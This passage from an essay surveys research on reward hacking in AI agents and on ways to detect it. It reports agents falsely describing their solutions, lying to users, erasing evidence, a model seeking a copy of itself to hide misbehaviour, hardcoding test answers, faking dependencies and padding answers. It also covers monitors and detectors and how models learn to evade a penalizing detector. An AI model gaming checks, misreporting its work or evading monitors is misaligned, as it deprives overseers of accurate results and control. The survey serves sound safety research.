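An agent can also inflate its results by describing them falsely. When peralice first checked the attempts the grading software had marked as cheating, the software seemed to be wrong, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. But the numbers in the code differed slightly from those in the descriptions, and the differences changed what the solutions did. A reviewer who read only the descriptions would have counted the attempts as legitimate.

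METR found similar behavior when it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or unauthorized steps to complete the work or make it look complete, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Some apparently successful attempts at long tasks turned out to involve cheating. The incidents METR classed as deceptive include lying to users and erasing evidence. OpenAI told METR about attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior.

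METR drew these incidents from company reports and its own tests, so they show what agents do on some hard tasks but not how often they do it in everyday use. An agent that falsely reports success on a fixed share of its failures will make more false reports when the work is harder. Suppose it misreports half of its failures. If it completes 80 of 100 tasks, it reports 90 successes, of which 10 are false. If it completes only 40, it reports 70 successes, of which 30 are false.

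Outside benchmarks, users often have little evidence of how well an agent performed except its own report, like shareholders who see only the published accounts.

### Work without a reliable score

Even if developers could remove all the cheating from a score, the remaining gain would apply only to the kind of work the score covers. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

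Newsroom America reports that models continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a computer can check but were weaker on work that required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Measured gains can overstate how much agents have improved overall even when the agents don't cheat. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so models may improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure. A coding agent that doubles its time horizon without cheating has made real progress at coding, but it probably hasn't improved as much at choosing research projects.

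## What a better checker does to the mix in AI training

Firms with stricter auditors tend to inflate their accruals less but may manipulate their operations more. AI researchers can look for a similar shift more directly by training the same model twice and changing only the checker.

### The same training with a weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using open-ended medical and scientific questions, which a program cannot mark as right or wrong. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as naming three symptoms of a disease. A language model, the verifier, judged which criteria an answer met. The reward was the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the verifier credits the first and the last,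 the reward is 0.7.

The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, twice in each of two subjects, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Within each subject, all other settings were identical. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which had no influence on the training, then judged the same answers against the same rubrics.

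To measure how much of the progress was false, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the verifier credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one. The *exploitation rate* is

weight of the new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits.

If the new credits are worth 10 points and the whole panel rejects 4 points' worth, the rate is 40 percent.

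| Subject | Verifier | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The rate covers only new credits, so 65 percent does not mean that two-thirds of the whole reward was false. The rate can also rise because real gains run out. If the panel rejects 39 of 100 new credits early on and 39 of 60 later, the rate rises from 39 to 65 percent even though false credits are being added at the same pace. Real gains did run out in the medical run with the weak verifier, where the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The model at first improved while inflating its score, and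 later only the inflation continued.

The medical models' scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, followed a similar course.

| Training step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

With the weak verifier, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. (Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at a quarter, but it is 19 percent when calculated from their published scores.) Even so, the model finished 6.3 points above its starting score, which is 62 percent of the gain with the strong verifier. A weak verifier can therefore produce real improvement, especially if developers know when to stop training.

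The stronger verifier reduced the amount of inflation but hardly changed its composition. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three types. In 36 percent, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35 percent, the credit depended on something the answer never stated, and in 29 percent the answer only loosely matched the topic. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

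All of these are grader-directed output, because the model had no test file or timer to tamper with. The experiment therefore can't show whether a better checker would turn tampering into something else. Each setting was also run only once, although two larger models trained with the weak medical verifier showed about the same rise in the exploitation rate.

### Padding that a good verifier accepts

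A verifier can apply a rubric accurately and still reward worse answers. In the medical run with the strong verifier, panel judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers, from before this training, on 78.4 percent. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
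|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90 percent of their weight went to including something, and less than 9 percent went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 30 claims will usually meet more criteria than one with 10, but it will also contain three errors instead of one.

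The padding resembles real activities manipulation that survives a good audit, because a verifier has no grounds to reject a paragraph that does contain what the rubric asks for. Reading the answer more carefully doesn't help, because the problem is what the rubric rewards.

However, this result shows only that some grader-directed output remained under the strong verifier, not that stricter checking increased it. The comparison between verifiers suggests that stricter checking reduced it. In medicine, the judges' overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the corresponding drops were 1.65 and 0.31. Answers also grew less with the strong verifier, to 2.8 times their original length in medicine instead of 4.1 times. If the model had padded more to make up for lost false credits, its answers should have been longer.

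The size of the remainder is uncertain. The judges had instructions to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which may have favored the original model. On HealthBench's questions, where the trained model's answers grew less, judges without a rubric preferred the original in only 57 percent of the cases that had a clear winner. HealthBench scores are not a neutral check on this either, because three-quarters of the weight in its rubrics also rewards answers for including things.

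Changing what the checker examines can help when more careful reading would not. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training a model to build web pages. When the judge saw only the code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. The team then had software click, scroll and fill in forms on each page, and based the reward on what happened. The code stayed about the same length, and test scores were higher.

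### Penalizing shortcuts during training

The Qwen team also trained agents to fix bugs in real software projects, with rewards based on test results. Many of these bugs already have a published fix, so an agent can pass the tests by finding it. The team had removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off internet access where the task didn't need it, but some agents still found shortcuts.

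The team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including the commands, the network traffic, the files the agent opened or edited, and the final patch. If the record matches a known type of shortcut, the training program reduces the reward. A reviewing agent periodically checks recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three benchmarks. A clean pass is one that the monitor did not flag.

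| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean passes | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Hacked passes | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Hacked share of passes (*q*) | 41.5% | 0.9% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, so a developer who saw only that figure would have thought the monitor did harm. The small model of the manager produces the same pattern when honest work and inflation compete for time.

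The main weakness of this result is that the same monitor was used for both training and scoring. If an agent learned a shortcut that the monitor doesn't detect, the passes it got that way would count as clean. For undetected hacks to account for the whole 20-point gain, they would have to make up at least a third of the monitored agent's clean passes. That is a large share, but the published figures don't rule it out. Penalizing the hacks a monitor detects can make hacking less visible without making it less common. A fairer test would use a separate reviewer whose verdicts never affect the reward, like the panel in the rubric experiment.

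The gain in clean passes may also overstate the gain in skill. An agent that looks up a fix might have been able to write it, but the scoring counts its pass as a failure. Suppose an agent can fix 60 of 100 bugs on its own but looks up the fix for 20 of those. Its clean pass rate is 40 percent. If training stops the lookups, the rate rises to 60 percent, although the agent has learned nothing new about fixing bugs. Developers would still want to stop the lookups, since they can't rely on finding a published fix for a new bug.

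Another result suggests which shortcuts survive when developers close off others. After the team secured the environment, agents passed in 60 percent of all attempts, 41 percent of those in which they tampered with the testing software, and 72 percent of those in which they retrieved an existing solution. Training would presumably favor retrieval. But agents may tamper more often on hard tasks, which would lower the 41 percent figure, and the team gives no comparable rates from before it secured the environment. The figures therefore don't show that agents switched from tampering to retrieval.

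### Correcting the training with a sample of audits

Independent audits are expensive, so developers may be able to check only some of the responses that earn reward. Moya and colleagues, whose analysis of the hacked share appears earlier, propose *projected audit correction*, a method for using such a sample. Each update has four steps.

1. The training program finds *g*, the change in the model's weights that raises the acceptance rate fastest. Ordinary training would simply move the weights in this direction.
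2. An auditor labels some of the accepted responses as correct or hacked. From the hacked ones, the program estimates *h*, the direction that raises the probability of hacks fastest.
3. The program removes the part of *h* that points along *g*. What remains is *h*⊥ = *h* − (*h*·*g*/‖*g*‖²)*g*.
4. It moves the weights in the direction *g* − λ*h*⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

The third step matters because the same weights produce both correct responses and hacks, so an update that moves away from hacks can also undo some of what the model has learned about solving the task. Removing the part of the update along *g* leaves the growth in acceptance unchanged, at least for a small step. Since every accepted response is either correct or a hack, any reduction in hacks must then come with an equal increase in correct responses.

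Suppose a model has only two weights, with *g* = (3, 0) and *h* = (1, 1). The direction that favors correct responses is *g* − *h* = (2, −1), and *h*⊥ is (0, 1). The table shows how fast each probability changes, in arbitrary units, when λ is 4.

| Update | Direction | Accepted | Hacks | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (3, 0) | +9 | +3 | +6 |
| Subtracting 4*h* | (−1, −4) | −3 | −5 | +2 |
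| Subtracting 4*h*⊥ | (3, −4) | +9 | −1 | +10 |

Subtracting *h* itself reduces hacks the most but slows the growth in correct responses. The projected version reduces hacks less but increases correct responses more. It has to be strong enough to stop hacks from growing, which in this example requires λ to be at least 3.

Moya and colleagues prove that the method reduces hacks and increases correct responses if the correction outweighs the pressure toward hacking. They assume that the audits are accurate and cover every hack the model might produce, that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct response, and that the program has the exact directions. The result holds only at the current point in training. If the correction also stays strong enough throughout the run, the hacked share falls toward a limit, and a stronger correction lowers that limit.

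An audit can't realistically cover every hack, but a sample can be enough if the audited hacks resemble the rest. If the auditor checks a random quarter of accepted responses, the program can count each hack it finds four times. The estimate of *h* is then right on average but noisier than one from a full audit.

They tested this on the small language model mentioned earlier, whose verifier checked only the last two digits of each answer. The task was to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. Each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits, so copying it was a hack. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct responses, 30 percent hacks and 40 percent responses the verifier would reject.

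| Training | Correct responses on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, no audits | 2.2% |
| Correction, auditing a quarter of accepted responses | 95.2% |
| Correction, auditing all accepted responses | 97.2% |

After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of responses, so almost all of them were hacks. With three-quarters fewer audits, the corrected model scored only 2 points lower. But this test is unusually favorable to sampling because all the hacks use the same trick, so any one of them can represent the others. Coding agents can cheat in many ways, and a small sample may miss a rare one until training has made it common.

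An audit of a company corrects the reported figure and may deter the manager from inflating it next year. Projected audit correction uses the auditor's findings to change the policy, making correct work more likely and hacks less likely. An owner has no equally direct way to turn an auditor's findings into better management.

### When the checker rejects correct work

Making a checker stricter often makes it reject some correct work, which can encourage hacking. In the earlier GRPO example, a hack earned a much larger adjusted reward when it was the only one of eight rollouts to pass. The same thing can happen when four of the other programs are correct, if the verifier demands an exact output format and only the hack's copied answers match it. The correct programs then get an adjusted reward of −0.38, so training discourages correct work and reinforces the hack.

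In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that coding agents hack much more when the tests are defective. They gave three agents 154 hard programming problems. In nine of them, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The table shows how often each agent wrote expected answers into its program or read them from the test file.

| Agent | 145 problems with sound tests | 9 problems with defective tests |
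|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 22.2% |

On some of the nine problems, the expected answer was an arbitrary choice among several valid ones, so an honest program had almost no chance of passing. The agents responded to these bad tests with grader-directed output. None of them edited the test files for these problems, although they could have.

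The percentages for defective tests represent only four, three and two problems. Gabor and colleagues identified two of the nine while reviewing the agents' work, so they may have been more likely to notice a defect where an agent had cheated. The experiment tested agents from 2025 after they had been trained, so it shows that false rejections can prompt hacking in a finished agent, but not how much hacking they would produce during training.

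False rejections are common in training too. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 percent of which were correct. Most of these correct answers had been rejected because of differences in language, format or notation. Repairing the verdicts raised the trained model's accuracy from 51.8 to 54.5 percent. Attempts to strengthen a checker can also cause false rejections. In another study they cite, language models wrote extra tests to catch wrong programs, but 61.9 percent of these tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

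For errors that occur at random, the two rates combine in a simple way. The strength of the learning signal is proportional to

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate.

If a test suite accepts 20 percent of wrong programs and rejects 5 percent of correct ones, its J is 0.75. A stricter suite that accepts 5 percent of wrong programs but rejects 30 percent of correct ones has a J of 0.65, so the policy learns more slowly from it. In the experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, false acceptances did somewhat more damage than false rejections at the same J.

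The formula does not apply to errors that a policy can learn to trigger, and these can do far more harm. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, and the model still reached 72 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent with correct rewards. In another, the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent.

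This distinction helps explain why a leaky test suite sometimes does little damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) preregistered the main analyses and trained a small coding model on 250 problems, using either about three tests per problem or about a hundred different tests per problem. Each version ran five times for 400 steps. The model trained on the short suite earned 8.37 points more reward, but on held-out problems it ended only 0.20 points behind, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. Since training raised held-out scores by only 2 or 3 points on the main set of problems, falling 0.74 points behind would still be a substantial loss.

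The better suite therefore corrected the measurement but did little to improve the model. The share of wrong programs among those that passed did not rise, even in later runs of 800 steps with two other small models. The models had made the same kinds of mistakes before training. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had no single trick to reinforce. In the rubric experiment, by contrast, a longer answer could earn extra credit on almost any question, and the exploitation rate rose.

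Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs from the main experiment that passed the short suite and failed the long one. Only 47.6 percent were clearly wrong. The rest included correct programs that the long suite rejected, programs that failed on invalid test inputs, and programs that ran out of time. Under the first set of rules, reviewers had judged 68.8 percent to be wrong, and the figure fell as they found more faults in the tests. A developer who treated every disagreement between the suites as a hack would have counted roughly twice as many hacks as there were.

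Developers can reduce the harm by removing defective tasks. The Qwen team used a reviewing agent to filter out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

Another remedy is to let the agent report that a task can't be done. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, describes agents that had to set up software whose tests required an unobtainable package. One agent faked the package in all 16 runs without a rule against doing so, and still faked it in 15 of 24 runs with a rule. In a simpler system that combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem, two models faked nothing in 16 runs. The samples are small, and the results come from prompting, not training. But they fit the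 model in which a manager with a fixed target has less reason to manipulate if missing the target is acceptable.

### An experiment that would test for a shift

None of these studies tests whether blocking one kind of hack leads to more of another, which is the question accounting researchers ask about stricter audits. *SimHack* (2026) has most of what such a test would need. It uses a single pool of programming problems in two environments, each with a different loophole. An agent can earn full reward in one by writing a test function that passes its own faulty program (tampering), and in the other by memorizing the examples in the problem statement (grader-directed output). A separate set of tests, typically dozens per problem, shows which programs are correct.

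Researchers could use it for the comparison suggested earlier, which trains copies of one checkpoint with tampering either possible or blocked. They would put both loopholes in the same environment, start from a checkpoint that already uses each one occasionally, and train several copies under each condition. The separate tests would label every program but affect the reward only through the verdict on correct programs, which both groups share.

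The table shows two possible results per 1,000 attempts at the end of training.

| | Tampering | Memorizing | Correct | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both loopholes open | 300 | 100 | 400 | 200 |
| Tampering closed, no shift | 0 | 100 | 550 | 350 |
| Tampering closed, shift | 0 | 250 | 450 | 300 |

Researchers would need to count memorized programs as a share of all attempts. As a share of hacks, memorizing rises from 25 to 100 percent in both cases, only because tampering has disappeared. As a share of accepted programs, it rises from 12.5 to 15 percent even when there is no shift.

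A further pair of runs could give partial credit for each test passed. A smaller shift in those runs would suggest that the need to reach a pass mark causes it, as the model of the manager with a fixed target predicts. Closing the loophole could still be worthwhile even if it causes a shift. In the last row of the table, memorizing more than doubles, but the agent also writes 50 more correct programs than with both loopholes open.

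## Telling real gains from inflation in training logs

Moya and colleagues prove that a stored record of every prompt, response and verdict from a training run is not enough, in general, to separate correct passes from hacked ones. This holds even when the record also includes the model's weights, the probability of every response and the direction of every update, as long as the verifier's verdicts are the only information about correctness.

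Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, and the verifier accepts both. Three cases fit those verdicts.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Correct | Correct |
| Case 2 | Correct | Hack |
| Case 3 | Hack | Correct |

Both responses earn a reward of 1 in every case, so training changes the weights in the same way and leaves the same log. A monitor that uses only the log therefore raises an alarm as often in case 1, where nothing is wrong, as in case 2, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate. Knowing that one of the two responses is a hack doesn't help, because a monitor that picks B is right in case 2 and wrong in case 3. For any accepted response, the monitor is wrong at least half the time in some case that fits the record.

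The same ambiguity limits attempts to correct the training. An update that makes B less likely removes hacks in case 2 but correct responses in case 3. No adjustment based on the log alone can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses. That includes regularization, which limits how far training can move the model. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier does not help.

These proofs treat every case that fits the verdicts as possible. In practice, someone who opens response B and finds a list of copied answers can rule out cases 1 and 3. The log contained the text of B, but the reader had to know what a correct program looks like. Developers can bring in such knowledge through audits, which label particular responses, or through held-out tests. They can also assume, as they do when they use automatic detectors, that hacks look different from honest work in some specific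 way, but that assumption can be wrong.

### Estimating the real gain from audits

Suppose the pass rate rises from 40 percent at an early checkpoint to 70 percent at a late one. An auditor checks 200 random passes from each checkpoint and finds that 5 percent of the early ones and 30 percent of the late ones are hacks. The clean pass rate is p(1 − q), where p is the pass rate and q is the share of passes that are hacks. It rises from 38 to 49 percent, so only 11 of the 30 points are real.

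The standard error of that estimate is

√(0.40² × 0.05 × 0.95/200 + 0.70² × 0.30 × 0.70/200) = 0.0235,

or about 2.3 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 16 points, if there are enough rollouts to make the pass rates themselves nearly exact. Most of the error comes from the late checkpoint. Auditing 85 early passes and 315 late ones, instead of 200 of each, would narrow the margin from 4.6 to 4.0 points at no extra cost. Each pass should come from a different prompt, because several rollouts of one prompt may share the same hack.

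Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose this one catches 80 percent of hacks (the sensitivity) and clears 95 percent of correct responses (the specificity). The true hacked share at the late checkpoint is then

q = (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.33.

The early figure needs the same correction, because an auditor who wrongly flags 5 percent of correct responses would report 5 percent as hacks even if there were none.

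| | Early | Late | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Hacked share according to the auditor | 5% | 30% | |
| Clean pass rate | 38% | 49% | 11 points |
| Hacked share after correction | 0% | 33% | |
| Clean pass rate after correction | 40% | 46.7% | 6.7 points |

The correction also widens the margin of sampling error to about 6 points. The audits now barely show that there was any real gain, even though the auditor was right most of the time. Developers who want a firmer answer need more audits or a more accurate auditor, and they have to measure the auditor's error rates on responses whose correctness they already know.

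The clean pass rate can also rise because the verifier rejects fewer correct responses. Moya and colleagues assume it never rejects any, but show in an appendix what changes if it does. Suppose 8 percent of all early responses were correct but in the wrong format, and only 1 percent of the late ones were. By the uncorrected figures, the share of correct responses then rises from 46 to 50 percent, and the other 7 points of the 11-point rise in the clean pass rate come from learning the format. Auditing some rejected responses as well would reveal this.

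### When reward and quality part ways

Audits are slow, so most developers will first compare the training reward with a score that training does not use. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the difference exactly measurable. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following and healthcare prompts, with a language model judging its answers. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a set format. Subtracting the first judge's score from the total shows how much of the reward came from this shortcut.

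The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started earlier on features that already tended to accompany good answers, and these shortcuts are also the hardest to distinguish from progress. On the healthcare prompts, blessings were about as common in good answers as in poor ones during the first 60 steps, and the model began exploiting them at step 68. The odds of self-praise were only about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, and the model did not exploit it until step 460.

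Some of these runs mixed real gains with inflation. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a bonus raised that to 47.4. Training with a bonus for particular words raised it only to 44.4, about a third of the gain without a bonus. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

In ordinary training, developers cannot measure the shortcut exactly and must use a held-out score instead. A constant gap between the training and held-out scores means little, since the held-out tasks may simply be harder. A growing gap is more informative, but the model could be memorizing its training tasks without exploiting the verifier. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Small held-out sets add noise. The same book describes an evaluation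 whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. At 50 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and 2 with 500.

### Finding the start of hacking from the log

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an AI agent that reads a training log and estimates when hacking began. The agent receives the rubric and each step number, prompt, response and total score, but not the two judges' separate scores. It compares early and late responses, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often that shortcut occurs and narrows down when it started. The table compares the best version of the agent with a simpler monitor that judges the model's written reasoning one step at a time.

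| Run | Actual start (step) | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Healthcare, particular words | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Healthcare, blessings | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Healthcare, self-praise | 460 | 454 | Missed |

The "actual start" is approximate because it depends on the researchers' thresholds for the size of the bonus and the frequency of the shortcut. For the format run, reasonable thresholds put the start between steps 301 and 443, so the agent's estimate of 383 is not clearly wrong.

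The agent does not contradict Moya and colleagues' proofs, because it relies on hacks being recognizable habits that spread during training. A hack already common at the first step would show no such spread. The researchers also planted only one conspicuous shortcut per run, and all six runs in the comparison contained hacking, so the comparison did not test for false alarms.

### A stopping signal from the model's own probabilities

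Mahmoud and colleagues, who ran the earlier comparison of weak and strong verifiers, propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They call it the *self-internalization gap*. At each checkpoint, the model writes ten answers to each of 300 test prompts with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable the model would find the same answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it.

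The averages are taken over tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. If they are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the model's ordinary answers have become more like those it writes when it can read the rubric.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the reward from the panel of stronger judges. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, because two curves that both rise and then level off will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward, while the training reward was still at or near its highest at the end of training. With the weak verifier, a developer who watched the gap instead of the training reward would have stopped close to the right time rather than continuing. Two larger models trained with the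 weak medical verifier showed the same pattern.

However, a margin of 100 steps is wide for medical runs that lasted about 450 steps, and the researchers ran each setting only once. Developers also cannot tell from the gap how much of the reward is false or which answers earned the false part. The gap depends on the model writing good answers when it sees the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues checked that those answers did not get worse during training, and other developers would have to check this too.

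### How early the answer is ready

Some detectors score individual responses. One of them, TRACE, is based on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less effort than doing the task (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*). It cuts off a model's written reasoning at several points, forces an answer each time and records the average reward. It then plots reward against the share of the reasoning used and measures the area under the curve.

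Suppose the reasoning is cut at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its length. A genuine solution might score 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, giving an area under the curve of 0.26. A model that copies a leaked answer might score 0.8 with no reasoning and 1 at every later cut, giving an area of 0.98. TRACE flags a response if its area exceeds the model's average before training.

The researchers tested this by hiding the correct answer to each math problem in its ID number. They measured detection accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of hacks a detector finds with the share of its flags that are right. The maximum is 1. In one test on a small model, TRACE scored close to 1 in math, while a much larger model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. In another experiment, the verifier accepted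 any negative number. The model learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of its answer, so there was almost nothing suspicious to read. TRACE still detected the hack because the forced early answers were negative too.

Real improvement can cause false alarms, much as good performance can look like manipulation in accrual models. A model that has become good at a type of problem may reach the answer early and still write out the rest of the reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring this effect on problems without loopholes and raising the detection threshold to match. The method also fails when the model writes no reasoning, which one of their smallest models learned to do, or when it can guess the answer, as in multiple-choice questions. If the model already hacks before training, the threshold is too high from the start.

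### Gradient fingerprints

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) examine how the model's weights would have to change to make a response more likely. Two responses with similar wording may require different changes if the model produced them in different ways.

The method picks the five layers that most transform the model's internal state and adds a small set of adjustable weights to each. It then calculates the change to these weights that would favor the response and compresses the result into a short list of numbers, the *fingerprint*. A standard clustering algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups. An expert reads the 16 most typical responses in each group and decides which group contains the hacks. The experiments used a language model as the expert.

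On programming problems with leaked solutions, the fingerprints had an F1 score of around 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.1 for a model that read the reasoning. On multiple-choice logic questions, the scores were about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. In math, the fingerprints identified hacks from the earliest checkpoints, when the other methods still missed many.

Accuracy dropped once hacks exceeded 90 percent of responses, because the algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. It should also have trouble when there are no hacks, because it still produces two groups. These might differ only in the type of problem, and the expert would have to notice that neither contains hacks. Developers should therefore not treat the size of the "hacking" group as the share of responses that are hacks.

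### Internal activations

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) searched a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while it reads and writes, for a general concept of taking a shortcut. They wrote pairs of sentences on everyday subjects that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut, and averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs. This average is a direction, and a response's score is how far its activations point in that direction.

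They then trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the test function. A randomly chosen hack had a higher shortcut score than a randomly chosen honest attempt 97 percent of the time (this is the AUC, and guessing would give 50 percent). Directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 51 to 57 percent, so the score was not just reflecting a general change in writing. But a rewritten test function is easy to find without looking inside the model, so the result is weaker evidence that the direction would reveal a hack that is not visible in the code.

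The same experiment shows why the timing of an audit matters. Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but mostly failed because their own programs could not pass the rewritten versions. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly attempted honest solutions. When those earned little reward, the models went back to rewriting the tests, now with versions that passed everything. An audit at step 20 would have found little hacking and given false reassurance. The return to hacking depended on how much reward honest solutions earned. On easier problems, one of the two models never returned to hacking, and limiting how many correct solutions could influence each update made both return to it sooner.

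### Labels for attempts and labels for successes

Researchers have to decide what counts as a hack before they can train a detector on examples. For *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems and gave each two labels. The first label shows whether the final files contain a shortcut, such as a deleted test or a copied answer. The second shows whether they contain a shortcut that worked, meaning that the attempt passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

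Where agents could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful hacks were bad at finding attempts, with AUCs from 0.13 to 0.65. Some of them usually rated honest work as more suspicious than a failed hack. Detectors trained on all attempts reached 0.96 or more. The hacked share depends on successful hacks, but tracking attempts as well gives earlier warning of a habit that training might reinforce.

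The best version that didn't require running the language model again combined the model's activations with simple features of the final files. It had an AUC of 0.997 and added 8 milliseconds per response. The file features alone reached 0.985, so most of these shortcuts were visible in the code. Unlike the final files, activations are available before the agent finishes writing.

As in fraud prediction, even an accurate detector can mislead when shortcuts are rare. The combined detector found 99 percent of shortcuts and flagged 1 percent of honest attempts. About a fifth of the attempts in the test data were shortcuts, because the prompts had permitted them. Under a neutral prompt, the rate was 0.9 percent. The table shows what 10,000 attempts would produce if the detector's error rates stayed the same.

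| Shortcuts among 10,000 attempts | Shortcuts flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,980 | 80 | 96% |
| 90 | 89 | 99 | 47% |

The detectors' error rates may change. On a different set of problems, one activation detector's AUC fell to 0.63, while another's stayed at 0.92. Developers can use any of these detectors as a cheap auditor in the earlier calculation, but only after measuring its sensitivity and specificity on audited responses from their own run.

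Researchers also have to keep a detector out of the reward if they want to measure with it. When Jiang and colleagues penalized responses that a text-based detector flagged, the detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240. The model had learned to write shortcuts with few comments, and the detector missed 339 of 344 shortcuts. An activation detector not used in training still flagged 96 percent of them. Activation detectors held up better as penalties, at least over runs of up to 360 steps.

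### Planted loopholes

Developers can also plant a loophole and record which models use it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave models text games and a simulated file system containing a hidden file with the solution, or game code with an exploitable bug. The software automatically flags any use of these loopholes, so nobody has to judge the model's intentions or read its reasoning.

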